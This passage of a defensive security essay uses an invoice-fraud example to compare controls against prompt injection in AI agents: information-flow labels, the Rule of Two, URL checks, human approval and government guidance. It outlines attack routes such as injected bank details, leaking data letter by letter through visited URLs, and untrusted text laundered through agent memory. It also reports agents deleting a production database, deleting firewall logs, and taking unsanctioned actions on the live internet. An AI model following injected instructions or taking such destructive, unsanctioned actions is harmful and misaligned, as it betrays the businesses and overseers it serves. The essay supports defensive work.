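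An attacker would struggle to exploit this, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so that text can't prompt it to write such code. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference that still lets an outsider learn something from whether a program finishes. Their proof doesn't contradict Schneider, because their system may also stop harmless runs.

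### Three simpler rules

The rule from Willison and Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, is a coarse kind of integrity label. It gives the whole context one level of authority. If the context contains text from several parties, the natural extension is:

*authority* = *authority*(party 1) ∩ *authority*(party 2) ∩ …

If the assistant read emails from the packaging supplier and the haulage firm in one session, it could do only what both suppliers are allowed to do, so it couldn't file an invoice for either. Using a separate session for each email would let it file the invoices but not pay them. The closest measurement is in the table above, where the ordinary agent's success on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% with label checks.

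Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the same combination that Parkinson and colleagues would prohibit: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and a way to change something or communicate externally. Meta allows an agent all three in one session only if a person or some other reliable check supervises it. For the accounts assistant, the company has to restrict one:

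- It could accept mail only from trustworthy senders. This wouldn't help, because the attacker writes from a known supplier's mailbox.
- It could remove access to supplier records and the payment system, and the assistant would then only sort mail.
- It could have a clerk approve each payment and outgoing message. This could stop the fraud if the clerk checks the account number.

Developers can apply the Rule of Two without labelling any data, which is its main attraction. But it treats a payment to the account on file the same as a payment to the attacker, so the clerk has to review both. Meta warns that people may confirm such requests blindly.

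OpenAI similarly looks for dangerous combinations, using source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the accounts assistant, supplier mail is a source and the payment tool is a sink. A designer then puts a safeguard between the two.

Safe Url is one such safeguard, for web addresses that might carry private data. It checks the exact address against an index of public pages, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a link to a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to open the link. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to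 sites that ask not to be catalogued.

An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, but the choice of address can still reveal them. For example, an attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet and get the agent to spell out a name by visiting the matching pages in order. Explicit secrecy permits this kind of leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests making such leaks harder by not letting an agent visit the same address twice in a session. The post also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about Safe Url and may leave it out of their products.

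### When the label is wrong

All of these systems need someone to decide correctly which sources to trust. If the company labelled all mail from known suppliers as trusted, the attacker's account number would pass the check, because the email does come from the supplier's mailbox. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted once an injection classifier has cleared it, but the system's guarantee would then be no better than the classifier.

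Labels can also get lost. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted text keeps its influence when an agent paraphrases it, bases a decision on it or stores it in memory. For example, the assistant might note on Monday that the packaging supplier has a new account, then treat that note as trusted on Tuesday. Their tracking tool detected such flows much better than a Fides-style baseline on 400 test scenarios. But it works offline, so it would be more useful for investigating a payment than for stopping one.

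Labelling too much data as untrusted causes what *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls label creep: restrictions spread through the data until the agent can't do anything useful. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by giving a blocked agent approved ways to continue instead of ending the task. It reports task success of 64.2–91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, though only under the policies it tested.

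### When the email has to shape the plan

Costa and colleagues classed 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the agent has to read something before it can determine what to do. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions inside. Fides blocks most of these because it is designed to stop agents from following instructions in untrusted files.

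Real work has the same problem, because some outside instructions are legitimate. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, and a supplier's request to split an invoice could be another. The company could limit the assistant to a fixed set of responses to supplier mail and send everything else to the clerk. This would suit routine invoices, but the clerk would have to handle more of the mail as it became more varied.

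Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's February exercise, the employee pasted the hostile prompt into the agent, so CaMeL would have treated it as the user's own request.

The bank-detail fraud could succeed in much the same way. After refusing the payment, the assistant might tell the clerk that the packaging supplier has changed banks and that the new account needs approval. This message accurately reports what the email said, and Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only alter an agent's text output. If the clerk believes the message and updates the supplier's record, the attacker's account number becomes trusted, and the next payment to it passes every check.

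## Which control stops which failure?

Labels stop the attacker's payment only until a clerk enters the new account number in the supplier's record. The other controls have gaps too, and adding a second control helps only if it works where the first one doesn't. The table shows what each control can do about seven failures, assuming the company has set the controls up competently.

| Failure | Network perimeter | Identity-based access control | AI firewall | Information-flow control |
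|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsider reaches an internal service** | Blocks the connection | Refuses callers without a valid credential | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Stolen credential** | Blocks its use from other networks or machines | Limits what the thief can do, and for how long | Nothing if the thief bypasses the agent | Nothing if the thief bypasses the agent |
| **Hostile instruction in an email** | Blocks forbidden destinations only | Caps the damage | Catches some | Blocks consequential actions based on untrusted data |
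| **Data leaving through an approved domain** | Nothing by itself | Can require the company's own account at that domain | Catches some recognisable data | Blocks recipients who may not read the data |
| **Hostile prompt pasted by the user** | Blocks forbidden destinations only | Caps the damage | Catches little | Can stop leaks, but not other harmful actions |
| **Agent's unprompted error** | Confines it to the systems the agent can reach | Prevents it if the agent lacks the authority | Catches some | Little |
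| **Harmful combination of permitted actions** | Can separate the systems involved | Needs shared limits or separation of duty | Needs a history of earlier actions | Stops combinations that leak data |

A thief with a stolen credential passes the identity check, so identity-based access control mostly limits the damage, through narrow permissions and short lifetimes. It can also make stolen tokens harder to reuse with DPoP, which @IT mentions. DPoP requires the caller to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token alone isn't enough. These measures fail if an attacker steals the key that signs the tokens, because the attacker can then forge a valid token for anyone. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), foreign attackers did this and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The perimeter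 is a useful second control here because if the payment system accepts connections only from the assistant's server, a thief on another machine can't use a forged token.

Integrity labels don't stop a hostile prompt that the user pastes in, but confidentiality labels still work because they restrict who may receive the data, no matter who gave the instruction. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a confidentiality label on the cloud credentials could have blocked their transfer to an outside address, though nobody tested this.

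Identity-based access control can block a harmful action, not just limit the damage, if the user lacks the authority for what the prompt requests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent had acted with the user's authority, the deletion would have failed for this insider, but it would have succeeded if an administrator had pasted the same text.

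When an agent makes an unprompted error, an AI firewall has no hostile text to detect, and the agent may be working entirely from trusted data. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an example at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. In May, an agent there ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Without that permission, it couldn't have deleted anything, regardless of what caused the error.

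Isolation is less effective against such errors than one might expect. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox already let them do more than anyone had intended, so they didn't have to escape from it. The task was a security exercise, so the rate of about 8% is weak evidence about agents that process invoices.

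Labels stop only some harmful combinations of actions. They keep the assistant from emailing supplier records to a stranger, but not from paying the same invoice twice, because both payments use trusted data and go to the right supplier.

### When do layers multiply protection?

Suppose one filter misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 0.5% of attacks get past both. The general formula is:

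*P*(both miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A misses)

If filter A misses 5% of attacks, filter B misses 10%, and they fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both. Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 50, and B misses 5 of those. If B instead misses 30 of those 50, the combined rate is 3%, and if it misses all 50, the rate is 5% and B adds nothing. B's own miss rate can be 10% in all three cases, so a company can't calculate the combined rate from separate tests and has to run both filters on the same attacks.

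Two filters built on similar models may well miss the same attacks, and so may filters that lack the same information. If every filter has only the text of the hostile email, a third or fourth filter would probably add little.

Layers that check different things can stop more attacks than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose half of all hostile emails ask for a payment to a new account and the other half ask for the list of suppliers. A rule on account numbers misses the second half, and a rule on who may receive supplier data misses the first. Each rule misses 50% of attacks, but no attack gets past both, whereas multiplying the miss rates gives 25%. Two rules that both compare account numbers would let 50% through.

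Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) deliberately combine different kinds of layers in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. One component learns how much of the user's data each task needs and withholds the rest. A separate firewall applies fixed rules to everything that enters or leaves, so mistakes in the learning component can't loosen them. Each task gets a new agent that ends when the task does, which keeps an injection from carrying over into the next task.

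The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend overlapping layers. For actions with moderate stakes, they propose that several agents approve the action. But if those agents run on the same model and read the same email, their votes are far from independent, and three approvals may give little more protection than one.

Layers also add false alarms, so a company that keeps adding filters may lose more genuine mail with each one while stopping few extra attacks.

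### Is a human reviewer an independent layer?

A person who approves an agent's actions has information and common sense that a filter lacks, but can still make the same mistake as the agent. For example, the clerk may believe the assistant's mistaken report that the packaging supplier has changed banks. The payment system would be safer if it showed the clerk the requested account number beside the one on file. To confirm a change, the clerk should phone the number in the company's records, since a number in the email may belong to the attacker.

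Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they were careless. If 95% of the prompts were for harmless actions, approving 93% could reflect excellent judgement. Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful requests that users approved, which is the important number.

Sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to get 100 in a day would get about 16. Developers then have more time for each prompt and don't have to review actions that the sandbox has already made fairly safe. They probably review the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic reports no approval rate for those.

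Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. They watch how the work is going overall and step in when something looks wrong. This can work for a programmer who understands the commands and can undo most changes. It's less suitable for payments, because the money may be gone before the clerk notices a mistake.

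@IT reports that NIST compares approval fatigue to the way people who get too many login confirmation requests on their phones start accepting them by reflex. NIST adds that relying heavily on approvals may weaken accountability, presumably because the log then records approval by someone who didn't really examine the action. NIST describes an alternative called a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range.

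For the accounts assistant, a flight plan might cover invoices that match a purchase order, are paid to the account on file and stay within the daily cap. The clerk would then review only the exceptions, which might be a few changes of bank details a month instead of dozens of routine payments a day. With less to review, the company is also more likely to keep the control switched on. As Zhang and colleagues note, people tend to reject or disable security measures that are too burdensome.

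### Which control should come first?

David C wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system can do, and to rely less on keeping hostile text away from the model. He tells buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. Anthropic recommends containing the agent's environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. OpenAI expects some manipulation to succeed and tries to limit its impact by putting safeguards between sources and sinks.

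Security vendors tend to start with inspecting what an agent does. In TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, an executive at Cato Networks argues that a successful login proves only that the system recognises the agent, and that the real risk begins afterwards. He wants security teams to inspect prompts, responses, tool use and data movement while the agent is working.

Much of this is a difference in emphasis. Anthropic inspects tool results as they arrive, even though this adds delay. The Cato executive asks for network restrictions, rate limits and minimal permissions for fully autonomous agents. David C accepts that techniques such as marking outside content make attacks harder. They all recommend several layers of defense, and none expects a filter alone to be enough.

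Anthropic and David C differ on what the fixed limits should cover. Anthropic's containment mainly restricts what an agent can reach, which suits a coding agent that can do most of its work offline. David C's safeguards restrict the agent's actions, including those it takes through a tool it needs. The accounts assistant has to reach the payment system, so containment doesn't stop the £8,400 payment, but a rule on the account number does. OpenAI's approach leads to the same rule. David C's order seems better for this assistant.

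The vendors' case for AI firewalls is strongest when no fixed rule can describe an action, such as writing a reply to a supplier. Inspection is a weak justification for broad permissions because an inspector that estimates intent will miss some attacks. A company that sells the inspector has a reason to understate this risk.

The deepest disagreement is over whether to deploy some agents at all. David C says a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that companies give up more by not using them as agents grow more capable, and that the benefits favour adoption if the damage can be capped. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Anthropic does accept that some risks are too high, and in April 2026 it held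 back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the damage the model could do. To help decide, a company can work out the worst loss its fixed limits would allow if every filter failed.

### What official guidance asks of deployers

The most cautious advice of 2026, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping low-value tasks. On a strict reading, the accounts assistant could sort the mail but shouldn't pay anyone. The agencies aren't entirely consistent, though, because they also recommend requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for "high stakes actions".

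One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the accounts assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments, which the logs record as the actions of a trusted agent. The agencies advise checking permissions at each action, giving reading and acting to separate agents, and increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. The company could start by letting the assistant prepare payments for a clerk to submit. Later, it could let one agent read the email and another, with no access to the mailbox, make the payments.

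Governments agree most on least privilege. Official guidance in Singapore and China also tells companies to limit an agent's tools or permissions to what the work requires. When the principle is applied fully, permissions change with the task and any increase needs explicit authorisation. The agent's developer has to make such narrow permissions possible, and the company that deploys the agent has to decide which further actions need fresh approval. A cloud provider can supply the isolated environment, but it can't make that decision for the company because it doesn't know details of the business, such as which suppliers are owed money.

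*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out NIST's ten principles on agent identity. According to Biometric Update, NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that organisations should apply the principles according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. The principles would presumably need to be applied strictly to an agent that makes payments, with a person involved when the risk is higher.

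NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also published ten voluntary practices in October for handling agents that go wrong. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but deployers can use them too. They include strict lists of approved network destinations behind a monitored gateway, quick ways to stop an agent, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm containment before agents resume work.

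Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that undermine the operator's limits. It excludes the fraud against the accounts assistant because it treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. The £8,400 payment would therefore be an ordinary security incident, but it could be a control incident if the agent had made it on its own initiative. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. A company that discovers a wrong payment may not know at first which kind of incident it has, so it needs one plan that covers both, starting with stopping the agent, calling the bank and preserving the record of what the agent read.
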